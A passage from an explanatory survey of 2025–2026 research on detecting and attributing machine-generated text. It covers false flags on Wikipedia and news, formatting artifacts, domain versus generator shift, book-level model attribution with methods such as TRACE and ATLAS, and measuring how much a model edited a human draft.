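Their best version used DeBERTa, a newer network of the same type, and caught 90.6% of M4's machine texts. It also wrongly flagged 18.6% of M4's human texts, compared with 0.6% on familiar questions and answers. In the school where 100 of 1,000 essays are ghostwritten, the M4 rates would produce about 91 correct flags and 168 false ones. On a larger mixed collection that includes web pages and Reddit posts, the same detector wrongly flagged 44.5% of human texts.

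### Wikipedia introductions

In *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox*, Morloher, Reschke and Mady (2026) examined false flags on formal writing. They trained RoBERTa on a varied collection of human and machine texts. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector wrongly flagged 1 of 1,199 human-written news articles cut to about 150 words (0.08%), but 339 of 2,000 introductions to Wikipedia articles (16.95%).

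The news result looks better than it was, since the detector also missed 52% of the machine-written articles. Its AUROC on news was 0.995, so a lower threshold would have caught far more of them with few extra false positives. On Wikipedia the AUROC was 0.908, which means the scores for human and machine text overlapped more and no threshold would have worked as well.

Morloher and colleagues caution that the two tests used machine texts from different generators. This makes it harder to compare how many machine texts the detector caught, but it can't explain the rise in false positives, which depend only on the human texts.

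The reason for the rise is less certain. Morloher and colleagues used SHAP, which estimates how much each word moves a detector's score. In one wrongly flagged introduction, words such as "John", "original" and "an" each pushed the score towards "machine" by only about 0.015. Morloher and colleagues suggest that the detector associates formal, factual and even-paced prose with machines, but they did not measure how even or predictable the flagged texts were. The human texts in the training data, many of them from Reddit and other websites, may also have included too little encyclopaedic prose.

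Training data affected the result on news. When Morloher and colleagues trained the same network on HC3 Plus instead, it wrongly flagged 43.4% of the human-written news articles.

### Formatting mistaken for authorship

Some of the drop in detector performance on new domains has more to do with formatting than with style. Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026), in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, examined ten collections of scientific texts from six popular resources. In several, the human texts still had the line breaks of the original PDF, while the machine texts were unbroken blocks. Line breaks and three other formatting features were enough to separate human from machine texts with an AUROC of 0.996.

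A detector that relies on line breaks fails when human and machine text have the same layout. Detectors trained on collections with such formatting clues had a macro-F1 of 0.33 on benchmarks without them, about what a program would get by giving every text the same label. When Voznyuk and Grabovoy made the formatting uniform before training, the macro-F1 rose to 0.65. That is still a poor score, so formatting was only part of the problem.

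The number of paragraphs in a text can also mislead a detector. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on measured features of texts from a 2025 competition, and the number of paragraphs was the most influential feature. Human texts that it classified correctly had a median of 17 paragraphs, while those it wrongly flagged had a median of one. Although its F1 was about 80, it wrongly flagged 2,753 of 3,720 human texts (74%) in a test on 10,000 texts from the same competition as the training data. Such a detector would be likely to wrongly flag a student's single-paragraph homework answer, whatever texts it was trained on.

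### No domain is hardest for every detector

Two further studies report conflicting results for legal writing. In *C-HAT-Bench* (2026), a Chinese benchmark with five domains, law was the easiest for both zero-shot and trained detectors, and literature and news were generally harder. *WaveDetect* (2026) reports that Binoculars and two other detectors did relatively well on unfamiliar domains overall but much worse on legal text. The table lists the extremes in each study.

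| Study | Detector | Hardest | Easiest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | RoBERTa, domain left out | BBC news, five-sentence stories | Reddit arguments |
| El Attar and colleagues | Linear classifier, domain left out | Wikipedia paragraphs, five-sentence stories | Scientific abstracts, BBC news |
| Qing and colleagues | 14 existing detectors | Academic writing, news | Questions and answers |
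| Qing and colleagues | RoBERTa, trained on another domain | Exam essays, academic writing | Film reviews |
| Mady and colleagues | BERT | Scientific abstracts | Wikipedia |
| Mady and colleagues | RoBERTa | WikiHow, Wikipedia | Scientific abstracts |
| Morloher and colleagues | RoBERTa (false flags only) | Wikipedia | News |
| *C-HAT-Bench* | Zero-shot and trained | Literature, news | Law |
| *WaveDetect* | Three existing detectors | Law | Not clear |

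News is most often among the hardest domains, but in two rows it is among the easiest. Scientific abstracts and Wikipedia also appear in both groups. A domain's difficulty evidently depends on the network, its training data and the errors being counted, so a school can't use someone else's ranking to predict how a detector will do on its own students' lab reports. RADAR's failure in RAID was similarly specific to film reviews written by ChatGPT.

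### New domains compared with new generators

Five studies measured both kinds of shift, and the table shows their scores on familiar text and after each change. For Mady and colleagues, the domain column uses only the ChatGPT texts in M4, because the training texts also came from ChatGPT. The generator column uses Gemini's answers to HC3 Plus questions.

| Study | Measure | New domain | New generator |
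|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues, on FAID | Accuracy | 93.7% to 72.7% | 93.7% to 92.7% |
| *MAGE*, Longformer | Balanced accuracy | 90.5% to 68.4% | 90.5% to 86.6% |
| Qing and colleagues, RoBERTa | AUROC | 0.97 to 0.87 | 0.97 to 0.97 |
| Mady and colleagues, best version | Balanced accuracy | 99.6% to 90.6% | 99.6% to 99.5% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) or 91.0% (Gemini 3.0 Pro) |
| El Attar and colleagues | Macro-F1 | 0.90 to 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.62 |

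In the first three, a new domain worsened detection far more than a new generator did. Qing and colleagues' comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the detectors tested on a new domain had less varied training data. They had trained on only one domain and one generator, while those tested on a new generator had trained on all five domains and seven generators.

El Attar and colleagues found a slightly larger average loss from new generators, 11.7 points compared with 10.3. Much of that loss came from EleutherAI's models. Leaving them out caused a 35-point loss, while the average for the other six families was under 8.

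The held-out generators in FAID, MAGE and C-ReD were also about as old as those in the training data. Huang and colleagues' SnapJudge lost 36 to 64 points on newly released models, even though the domain stayed the same. Mady and colleagues found a smaller effect of the same kind. Text from Gemini 2.0 Flash barely lowered detection performance, but text from the newer Gemini 3.0 Pro lowered it as much as the new domains did. A new domain therefore reduces performance more than another generator of the same period does, but a major new model can reduce it at least as much as a new domain.

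The two losses also need different checks. A school can run a detector on essays its own students wrote before ChatGPT and count the false flags, which directly tests the detector on that kind of writing. It can't run a similar test for a model that hasn't been released yet.

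## Can a detector tell which model wrote a book?

Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, ran a detector on the full text of 14,419 self-published genre-fiction ebooks sold on Amazon. In 20% of the books, it flagged more than a quarter of the text as AI-generated. None of the 14,419 books disclosed whether they contained AI text. Such a result suggests that a model wrote much of a book, but it doesn't identify the model. Attribution methods try to do that, for example so that investigators can trace a harmful text to the company that runs the model.

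A detector can easily tell which model wrote a text if it has trained on text from every candidate model. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a simple fine-tuned classifier identifies known models with high accuracy even when the words of each text are shuffled, so much of the evidence must be in the vocabulary. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested texts of only about 90 to 220 words from five model families, including GPT and Claude. Several methods named the right family more than 99% of the time when the texts came from the same model versions and domains as the training data.

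### Why a detector must be able to decline

Those tests use a closed set of authors, in which every text comes from a model whose writing is in the detector's training data. For real books the set is open, because the author may be a model released last week, an obscure model, or a person.

An ordinary classifier can't report that a book came from a model outside its training data. Suppose it was trained on text from GPT, Claude and Gemini and is then given a book by Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It has to divide 100% among the three models it was trained on, say 55% for GPT, 30% for Claude and 15% for Gemini, so it attributes the book to GPT.

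The usual remedy is a threshold on the classifier's confidence. With a threshold of 70%, the classifier would output "none of these" for the Kimi book, but also for a real GPT book that scored 65%. A stricter threshold therefore gives fewer wrong names but misses more right ones. The user doesn't know in advance whether the author is in the training data, so the same threshold must apply to every book.

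### How GhostWriteBench was built

Shetty and colleagues released GhostWriteBench in March 2026 to test attribution under these conditions. Ten models, including GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote its 325 English books, which average 49,000 words. Generating them cost about $530.

Each model first wrote a detailed outline for a given genre and century, with plot points and word counts, and then wrote the book segment by segment. For each new segment, the prompt contained the outline, the previous segment and a running summary of the story. The prompts for the outline and the opening also included six snippets from books by human authors in Project Gutenberg, a free online library of mostly old books whose copyright has expired.

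DeepSeek wrote its books in about 40 segments of 800 words each, while GPT-5.1 used about 16 segments of 4,400 words. Average book length ranged from 20,500 words for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 88,100 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a detection method could identify some models by length rather than style.

Shetty and colleagues did remove several other clues. They cut the identifying pages at both ends of each book, deleted leftover markers such as "END", and searched the collection for repeated stock phrases. Their cleaning also removed curly quotation marks and other special characters, which can be strong clues. When Desai and colleagues asked frontier models to explain their attributions, the models associated curly quotes with GPT and a mixture of curly and straight quotes with Gemini.

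Besides its test on familiar genres and models, the benchmark has two harder tests, one on unseen genres and one on unseen models. In the unseen-genre test, the split between familiar and unseen genres differs for each model. For example, Kimi K2's familiar genre is fiction, and its unseen genres are history and science. Other models' training books include history, so a method that had learned to link history with those models would attribute Kimi K2's history books to the wrong model. For the unseen-model test, Shetty and colleagues left out one of the ten models at a time, trained on the other nine, and counted "none of these" as the right answer for the model left out.

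The experiment also varied the amount of training data. In each of three random selections, five models had 10 to 35 training books and the other five had 3 to 5.

### How TRACE makes a fingerprint

Shetty and colleagues' method, TRACE, compares books by how predictable each token is and how predictable the next one is. GPT-2 scores every token, so the method needs no access to the model that may have written the book. One version measures predictability by each token's rank in GPT-2's predictions, as GLTR does.

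Suppose 11 successive tokens have the ranks 1, 1, 4, 1, 1, 30, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 6. They make ten transitions (1 to 1, 1 to 4, 4 to 1 and so on). The table sorts the ranks into three groups and counts the transitions.

| Rank of token | Next token: rank 1 | Next token: ranks 2 to 10 | Next token: above 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Ranks 2 to 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Above 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

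Dividing each count by ten turns the table into a fingerprint whose cells add up to 1. TRACE sorts the ranks into at most 50 groups, with narrow groups for the common low ranks and wide ones for the rare high ranks. Without grouping, the table would need a row and a column for every rank. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so that table would have about 2.5 billion cells, nearly all of them empty even for a long novel.

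TRACE makes one reference fingerprint for each training book. It attributes a new book to the model whose reference is nearest, using the Jensen–Shannon distance:

distance = √(½ D(f‖m) + ½ D(g‖m))

Here f and g are the two fingerprints, m is their average, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The distance is 0 for identical fingerprints and 1 for fingerprints that don't overlap.

Suppose model X's reference matches the table except that its one transition from a rank above 10 leads to a rank-1 token. Two cells then differ, each with 0.1 in one fingerprint and 0 in the other, so the average of the two fingerprints is 0.05 in each cell. Each cell contributes 0.1 × log₂(0.1 / 0.05) = 0.1. The distance is the square root of the average of these two contributions, √0.1, or 0.32. Model Y's reference has 0.2 in the top left cell and 0.1 in each of the other eight, and its distance is 0.50.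 TRACE would name model X. If it accepted only matches closer than 0.3, it would return "none of these".

The other version of TRACE uses entropy, the expected surprise of GPT-2's predictions at each position. In the soup example, the entropies were 3, 1.75, 1.75 and 1.75 bits, so the consecutive pairs are (3, 1.75), (1.75, 1.75) and (1.75, 1.75). TRACE plots each pair as a point and smooths the points into a density map on a 50-by-50 grid. Entropy-JS compares two maps by their Jensen–Shannon distance, and Entropy-Norm compares their slopes.

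Pairs of adjacent values preserve information that an average loses. The sequences 1, 3, 1, 3 and 1, 1, 3, 3 have the same average, but only the second has the same value twice in a row. A classifier given only a book's average entropy had a macro-F1 of 0.33 on familiar genres, compared with 0.91 for Entropy-JS. Token order may not account for the whole gain, since the map also records how often each level of entropy occurs.

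### Unseen genres and unseen models

The table gives macro-F1 scores for models with 10 to 35 training books. The n-gram classifier, an older technique, counts short sequences such as runs of characters. BERT-AA is a fine-tuned BERT network, and DeTeCtive is a network trained to place texts by the same author close together.

| Method | Familiar genres | Unseen genres | Unseen models |
|---|---|---|---|
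| N-gram classifier | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.28 |
| BERT-AA | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.29 |
| DeTeCtive | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| TRACE, ranks | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.20 |
| TRACE, Entropy-JS | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| TRACE, Entropy-Norm | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.37 |

Most methods performed slightly worse on a new genre but much worse on a new model, because they kept attributing its text to previously seen models. Entropy-JS did best on unseen models, but it still often identified the wrong author.

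The n-gram classifier's score of 0.28 understates its ability. Shetty and colleagues also ran a test that mixed books by known and unseen models and measured the AUROC, the chance that a known model's book gets a higher confidence than an unseen model's. The n-gram classifier scored 0.90, almost as high as Entropy-JS (0.92) and well above DeTeCtive (0.81). Its confidence separated known from unseen models, so the threshold must have been in the wrong place.

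That threshold came from only two extra books per model. It was 0.40 in two of the three random selections and 0.75 in the third. The classifier's score on unseen models had a standard deviation of 0.35 across the selections, larger than the score itself. A threshold of 0.40 was probably too lenient.

TRACE has a clearer advantage when there are few training books. With 3 to 5 books per model, Entropy-Norm scored 0.67 on familiar genres, 0.49 on unseen genres and 0.51 on unseen models, while the n-gram classifier scored 0.40, 0.20 and 0.36. But TRACE needs long texts. The entropy versions became steadily more accurate up to about 10,000 tokens (roughly 7,000 words). Shetty and colleagues leave shorter texts as an open problem, so a school couldn't rely on TRACE for a student essay.

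### Relatives and new versions

When a method names the wrong model, it often picks a close relative, such as GPT-5.1 for a book by GPT-4.1. When Shetty and colleagues counted a relative's name as correct for unseen models, BERT-AA's score rose from 0.04 to 0.55 on those from the group with few training books. Only the GPT, Gemini and Qwen families had two models in the benchmark, so BERT-AA must have named the relative most of the time when there was one.

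For models from the group with many training books, BERT-AA's score instead fell from 0.29 to 0.09. These models' relatives usually had only a few training books, so BERT-AA probably hadn't learned to recognise the relatives well enough to name them.

Confusing two GPT models matters less to someone who only wants to identify the company. Ko and colleagues therefore tried to identify the model's family rather than the exact model. They trained on the oldest of four versions in each family and tested on the three newer ones. The best existing method's accuracy fell from 99.6% to 72.0%, while a change of domain lowered its accuracy by less than five points.

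Their own method, ATLAS, reached 84.3% on the new versions. It adapts a copy of an open language model to each family's writing and checks which copy gives the text's tokens the highest probabilities. It also limits each token's influence by adding at most 1 point per token to a family's total, however low the other copies' probabilities are. For example, if the GPT copy gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the Claude copy gives it 0.1, GPT gets 1 point and Claude gets 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5. This limit raised accuracy on new versions by more than four percentage points.

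ATLAS still chose among a fixed list of families. In a further experiment, Ko and colleagues gave it only GPT, Claude and Gemini to choose from, and it attributed 85% of Kimi K2.6's texts to Claude. It could reject a text if none of the three adapted copies explained it better than the original model did, but it rejected at most 0.4% of texts by Kimi and six other recent models, all from outside the three families.

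The resemblance may be real, because Anthropic has reported that Moonshot trained a model on Claude's output, a practice called distillation. ATLAS also correctly identified the source model for six models with known distillation histories. But Kimi K2.6's writing must have features of its own, because Claude Fable 5.2 attributed 77% of Kimi's texts to Moonshot in Desai and colleagues' tests.

Those tests used stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models, and Fable 5.2 had no list of candidates. It named the right company for 99.8% of texts by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models, but only 35% of texts by the other eight companies' models. It attributed nearly all of the texts by Kimi K3, the successor to K2.6, to Claude.

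Identifying the exact model was much harder. Fable 5.2 named the right one for 64% of texts from three models released before mid-2025, but for only 1 of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026. It usually named an older model from the same company instead. A publisher can therefore often use a frontier model to find out that a book came from Claude or GPT, but not which recent version wrote it.

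### Ten human authors

Shetty and colleagues also tested the methods on Project Gutenberg books by ten human authors, for which the right answer was "none of these". Both entropy versions of TRACE gave that answer every time, scoring 1.00. The n-gram classifier scored 0.48 and DeTeCtive 0.16.

A perfect result on so few authors is weak evidence, because with one book per author, ten correct answers out of ten would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 26%. The books are also old, and their prose may score as unusual under GPT-2 because of its age rather than because people wrote it, so the same result may not hold for a contemporary romance novelist.

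TRACE is supposed to answer "none of these" both when a person wrote the book and when a model it has never encountered did. Even when that answer is correct, a publisher would still need a human-or-machine detector to tell the two apart.

### Books in six languages

Research on attribution in languages other than English had mostly used short texts. *Authorship Attribution in Multilingual Machine-Generated Texts* (2025), which covers news in 18 languages, reports that existing methods varied widely in how well they worked. In September 2026, Greco and colleagues extended the work to books with MultiGhostBench. It contains 928 books in English, German, Italian, Spanish, Russian and Chinese, averaging 59,000 words each. Five models wrote them using the same outline-and-segment method: Gemini Pro, Gemini Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B.

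When training and test books were in the same language, the n-gram classifier went from one of the worst methods on unseen models to the best. With ample training books, it scored 0.98 on unseen models in English, compared with 0.73 for Entropy-JS, and it had the highest score in every language except Russian. Much of this change is probably due to its thresholds, which ranged from 0.66 to 0.96 and were mostly stricter than in GhostWriteBench. Having fewer models to tell apart may also have helped.

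In German, strict thresholds correctly led the classifier to leave all books by unseen models unattributed. But it also left some books by known models unattributed, which lowered its score from 1.00 to 0.80 on familiar genres and to 0.66 on unseen ones.

Greco and colleagues then trained each method in one language and tested it in another. They conclude that networks such as XLM-RoBERTa, a RoBERTa trained on many languages, can recognise a model across languages, while n-grams and TRACE depend much more on the language. The table shows macro-F1 for methods trained on Italian books. The last two columns show the results without the threshold, where the method always had to name a model.

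| Test language | XLM-RoBERTa | N-gram | Entropy-JS | N-gram, no threshold | Entropy-JS, no threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.98 | 0 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.29 |
| English | 0.94 | 0 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| German | 0.92 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Russian | 0.82 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| Chinese | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.14 |

Their conclusion holds for TRACE but not entirely for n-grams. Without a threshold, the n-gram classifier was about as good as XLM-RoBERTa in Spanish, English and Russian. With the threshold, it scored zero because its confidence never reached the required level, even though most of its answers were correct.

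One of the classifier's three feature sets replaces every letter with a placeholder and keeps only the punctuation, numbers and spacing. These patterns could carry over from Italian to Russian despite the different alphabet. They would be less useful for Chinese, which has its own punctuation marks and no spaces between words. The classifier also transferred poorly when its training books were in Russian or Chinese.

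XLM-RoBERTa also benefited from a lower threshold. Its threshold for Italian was 0.49, compared with 0.95 for the n-gram classifier, so it named a model far more readily. This raised its scores in other languages, where the right answer was always a model it knew. On Italian books by unseen models, where it should have declined to name one, it scored 0.20, while the n-gram classifier scored 1.00. Neither method could both recognise a known model in a new language and decline to name one when the book was by an unknown model.

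Italian was also the best language to train on. XLM-RoBERTa averaged 0.89 on the other five languages after training on Italian, but only 0.41 after training on Russian. More data didn't always help. Training on more Chinese books lowered the average from 0.82 to 0.63, perhaps because the network learned patterns specific to Chinese. Each language had at most 28 test books in familiar genres, so a single error could shift a score by several points, and small differences between languages may be due to chance.

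## Can a detector tell when a model only edited the text?

The attribution tests mostly used texts written entirely by one model, but people often ask chatbots to change text they already have. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) cites an OpenAI study of over a million ChatGPT conversations, in which about two thirds of the messages about writing asked the model to modify the user's own text.

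The table shows six versions of an invented paragraph. The last column gives the share of each version's words that came from a model, ignoring capitals and punctuation.

| Version | Who did what | Text | Model's words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | A student wrote it | The soup was cold again on friday so Sam and me gave it to the caretakers dog. He didnt want it either. | 0% |
| Corrected | A model fixed the draft's mistakes | The soup was cold again on Friday, so Sam and I gave it to the caretaker's dog. He didn't want it either. | 14% |
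| Polished | A model improved the draft's style | Friday's soup was cold once again, so Sam and I offered it to the caretaker's dog, who was equally unimpressed. | 45% |
| Mixed | The student wrote the first sentence and a model the second | The soup was cold again on friday so Sam and me gave it to the caretakers dog. Schools should invest in better meals. | 26% |
| Generated | A model wrote it on request | The soup in our canteen is rarely warm, and the bread is often stale. Many students simply go hungry until they get home. | 100% |
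| Revised | The student reworked the generated version | The soup in our canteen is never warm and the bread could stop a door. Most of us just go hungry till we get home. | 56% |

Neither "machine" nor "human" fully describes the polished version, because every event in it comes from the student but the model chose nearly half the words. In the revised version, the student chose much of the wording, but the complaints came from the model. The mixed version has a clear border between the student's writing and the model's, so a program could label each sentence correctly, but any single label for the whole text would be partly wrong.

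Text that a person wrote and a model polished has no border between human-written and model-written parts. Thai and colleagues point out that even if a model replaced every word of a draft with a synonym, the person and the model would both have contributed to the whole text.

Revising a model's draft doesn't remove all traces of the model either. In an experiment in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), 81 people revised machine-written drafts to match their own style. Their changes moved the drafts towards that style by about half a standard deviation, according to Kirichenko's summary in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026). But the revised drafts were still closer to the model's writing, and to other participants' revisions, than to what the same people wrote alone.

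### EditLens and the distance from a human draft

FAID has a third label for texts that a person and a model wrote together. Such a label would cover both the corrected version and the revised one. EditLens, from October 2025, instead estimates how much a model changed a human draft. Three of its four authors worked at Pangram.

Thai and colleagues collected human-written reviews, stories, news and educational web pages that predate ChatGPT. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash edited these texts using a list of 303 instructions, such as making a text more formal, and also wrote new texts to match the human ones. The researchers then measured how far each edited text was from its original in two ways. The first turns both texts into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and computes the cosine distance between them. The second counts the phrases in the edited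 text that have no close match in the original.

With cosine distance, the number that the detector learns to predict is:

target = (distance − 0.03) / (0.15 − 0.03)

Distances below 0.03 get a target of 0, and those above 0.15 get a target of 1. A text at 0.09, halfway between the limits, gets 0.5. Thai and colleagues set the lower limit by inspecting edits that seemed too small to matter, such as an added comma. The upper limit best separated the heaviest edits from texts that a model wrote from scratch. A human draft that a model rewrote thoroughly therefore counts as fully machine-written.

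The detector is a fine-tuned version of Mistral Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters. It receives only the edited text, so at best it can predict the average target for similar texts. Suppose half of the texts resembling the polished paragraph came from careful writers who had no help, and half were edits with a target of 0.8. The best prediction would be 0.4, which is wrong for both groups.

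Thai and colleagues chose cut-offs to turn the score into labels. The table compares EditLens with the version of Pangram available at the time, which had only two classes.

| Task | EditLens F1 | Pangram F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Human against any AI involvement | 95.4 | 83.7 |
| Fully machine-written against everything else | 94.1 | 89.0 |
| Human, AI-edited or machine-written (macro-F1) | 90.4 | 69.5 |

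The two-class F1 of 94.7 in the paper's abstract appears to be the average of the first two rows. About two thirds of the test texts involved a model, so a program that flagged everything would score about 81 in the first row. The three-class result is more impressive. GPTZero, which also has a "mixed" label, scored 72.7 on that task, and its F1 on the edited texts was 50.9, compared with 86.8 for EditLens. EditLens's three-class score fell to 86.6 on emails, a domain missing from its training data, and to 85.0 on text from an unfamiliar model, Llama 3.3.

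All of this assumes that distance is a good measure of editing. Thai and colleagues tested this by having three people with long experience of machine text compare two edited versions of each of 100 human-written texts and pick the one with more AI editing. Both versions were within 15 words of the original's length, so the readers couldn't choose by length. Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was 0.67 with cosine distance treated as a fourth reader and 0.66 with the phrase measure in that role. Both values indicate moderate agreement and exclude pairs that readers called a tie.

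The EditLens score also usually fell, as it should, when people edited machine text. In Beemo, a collection of model outputs that experts revised, it fell in 88.9% of documents.

In a case study, Thai and colleagues applied nine of the standard editing commands in the writing assistant Grammarly to 197 human-written texts, producing 1,768 edited versions. "Fix any mistakes" had the lowest median score, while "Summarize this" and "Make it more detailed" had the highest. The method is limited because it scores both summaries and added detail as heavy editing, even though a summary can consist entirely of the writer's own points and added detail has to come from the model.

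### AI writers and AI editors leave different traces

In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, Shan, Lee and Hao (August 2026) used 14 measurable features of style to test whether a model's edits leave a fainter version of the traces it leaves when it writes from scratch. They built GEN, the benchmark on which CPD later did well. Eight open models wrote about 40,000 texts for it, and three of the models edited human texts according to 31 instructions, producing 273,420 edited versions.

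Two features distinguished machine-written from human texts fairly consistently across models and domains. Lexical diversity, the variety of a text's vocabulary, averaged about two standard deviations higher in machine texts. Entropy averaged about one standard deviation higher. Here it measures how evenly a text uses different words, not how uncertain a model's predictions are. A linear classifier using all 14 features was 91.7% accurate, but only about 79% accurate for GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5.4-mini.

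For edited texts, Shan and colleagues compared each version with its own draft:

d = average change / standard deviation of the changes

Editing raised lexical diversity only slightly (d = +0.24) and lowered entropy (d = −0.28), the opposite of what generation does. The strongest effect was a drop in lexical density, the share of words that carry content rather than grammar (d = −3.10). The effect on entropy varied by model, and GPT-OSS-120B raised it (d = +0.44).

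A d of −3.10 means that density dropped very consistently, but not necessarily by much. If density fell by 3 percentage points on average and the changes had a standard deviation of 1 point, d would be −3. A detector has no draft to compare with, so a 3-point drop is hard to detect if human texts already differ from each other by more than that. This probably explains why the 14 features were much worse at separating edited texts from human ones than from machine-written ones. The table gives AUROCs for the linear classifier, a small version of EditLens, and the average of their scores.

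| Comparison | 14 features | EditLens | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human or machine-written | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| AI-edited or machine-written | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Human or AI-edited | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.94 |

EditLens's lower score in the second row may be partly by design, because it was trained to count heavy rewriting as machine writing. The linear classifier also had an advantage because it was trained on texts from GEN. EditLens worked better alone than in combination at detecting whether a model had edited a human text at all.

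These results cover only three open models as editors, but they suggest that a detector trained only on fully machine-written text may miss edited text because it has learned the wrong features.

### Which words did the model change?

*MIXDETECT* (Bao, Ren and colleagues, September 2026) describes a detector that scores each word instead of the whole text. For training, a program aligns an edited text with its draft and marks every word as kept, substituted or inserted. A substituted word gets an intensity between 0 and 1, depending on how much its meaning in context differs from that of the word it replaced. An inserted word gets 1.

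The detector learns to predict two numbers for each word from the edited text alone: the probability that a model changed it and the intensity of the change. Combining these predictions over a whole text gives:

magnitude = scope × intensity

Scope is the share of words that the model changed, intensity is how heavily it changed those words on average, and magnitude is the product of the two. In the polished paragraph, the model changed 9 of 20 words. If their average intensity is 0.58, the magnitude is 0.45 × 0.58 = 0.26. In the mixed paragraph, the model added 6 of 23 words at an intensity of 1, so the magnitude is also 0.26. A single score would not distinguish light changes throughout from a whole new sentence.

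MixDetect distinguished changed words from unchanged ones with an AUROC of 0.885. This figure pools words from different texts, so some of the success may come from recognising edited texts rather than finding the edits within them. MixDetect estimated scope better than intensity. For substituted words, the correlation between predicted and measured intensity was only 0.38. A version that predicted one combined score per word, instead of separate scores for scope and intensity, located edits better, with an AUROC of 0.945.

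On the Grammarly texts, adding detail mainly increased scope, while paraphrasing had a relatively large effect on intensity. MixDetect marks words that remain in the text, so it can't show deletions, even if a model cut half of a student's argument.

Bao and colleagues also tested whether people's own revisions look like AI editing, using 86 sets of essay drafts. The average magnitude was 0.0109 both before and after people revised their work, but 0.594 when a model edited the same drafts. In all 86 sets, the AI-edited version scored higher than both human versions. The evidence covers only one collection of essays, and the researchers warn against using MixDetect as the sole basis for a misconduct decision.

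Fixed cut-offs remain a problem in new domains. A version of EditLens built on RoBERTa had a three-class macro-F1 of 0.881 on text similar to its training data but 0.674 on the emails. The score for a version of MixDetect also trained on fully machine-written text fell less, from 0.916 to 0.865.

### Who created the text and who edited it

The amount of editing doesn't show who supplied the content. The polished and revised paragraphs have similar shares of machine wording, but the student drafted the polished one and a model drafted the revised one. *Beyond the Final Actor* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, July 2026) presented RACE, which tries to separate these cases by sorting text into four classes: human text, human text that a model polished, machine text, and machine text that someone revised to read as human.

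RACE assumes that an editor mostly changes the wording and keeps the creator's way of organising ideas. It splits a text into short units, usually clauses, and arranges them in a tree according to Rhetorical Structure Theory, which names the relations between parts of a text, such as cause or contrast. In the draft, the soup being cold is the reason for giving it to the dog, and the polished version keeps that relation. A neural network combines the wording of the units with the structure of the tree.

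Li and colleagues checked the assumption by comparing how often each relation occurred in different versions of a text. Human texts and their polished versions had a similarity of 0.92, compared with 0.84 for human texts and machine-written ones. Machine texts and their revised versions had a similarity of 0.95. The structure therefore carries information about the creator, although the differences are small.

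The table shows the share of each class that RACE identified at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Class | Identified |
|---|---|
| Human | 99.0% |
| Human, polished by a model | 83.6% |
| Machine | 74.2% |
| Machine, later revised | 75.4% |

RACE averaged 83.1%, compared with 79.7% for the best of 12 other methods. The random split of the data may have made this test easier, because versions of the same text could end up in both the training and test sets. When Li and colleagues instead held out a whole domain for testing, RACE's average fell to 76.3% on scientific papers, 59.7% on essays, 44.3% on news and 30.8% on creative writing. All the results come from one benchmark, and Li and colleagues advise against acting on RACE's classifications without a manual check.

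### How much editing makes a text ghostwritten?

In June 2026, Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues argued in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* that researchers had been mixing up two questions. The first is who produced each word and in response to which prompt, which is a matter of fact. The second is whether the result counts as "AI text", which depends on a rule, and benchmarks often apply one without stating it.

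The simplest rule labels a text as AI-written if its share of machine-written words reaches a set threshold. If every word the model changed counts, a 10% threshold labels even the corrected paragraph as AI text. A 50% threshold labels the polished paragraph as human and the revised one as AI. But if the student replaced two more words of the revised paragraph, the model's share would fall from 56% to 48% and the label would change to human, even though the model would still have come up with the complaints.

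Other rules apply to each sentence, its ideas or the request behind it. Dycke and colleagues identified seven kinds of rule in all. To compare them, they built AITDNA, a set of 362 texts by 99 writers who worked in an editor that logged every change and prompt. On average, these texts switched between human and machine wording about 23 times in 459 words, whereas those in the SemEval boundary task switched at most once.

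The table shows how two commercial detectors did when the rule changed but the texts stayed the same.

| What counts as AI text | Pangram F1 | GPTZero F1 | Allowed text that Pangram flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents with at least half machine wording | 0.93 | 0.91 | 16% |
| Sentences with at least half machine wording | 0.85 | 0.87 | 34% |
| Machine sentences that supply a key idea or answer the task | 0.44 | 0.45 | 56% |
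| Machine sentences from any request other than polishing | 0.25 | 0.26 | 60% |

The scores in the last row look too low. Pangram's results in the second row imply that it caught about 96% of the machine-written sentences. Every forbidden sentence is machine-written, so Pangram should have caught nearly all of them and scored about 0.7. An open detector that flagged almost everything scored 0.57. The last column supports the argument better. Pangram flagged many sentences that the rule allowed, because the finished text doesn't contain the request that led to it.

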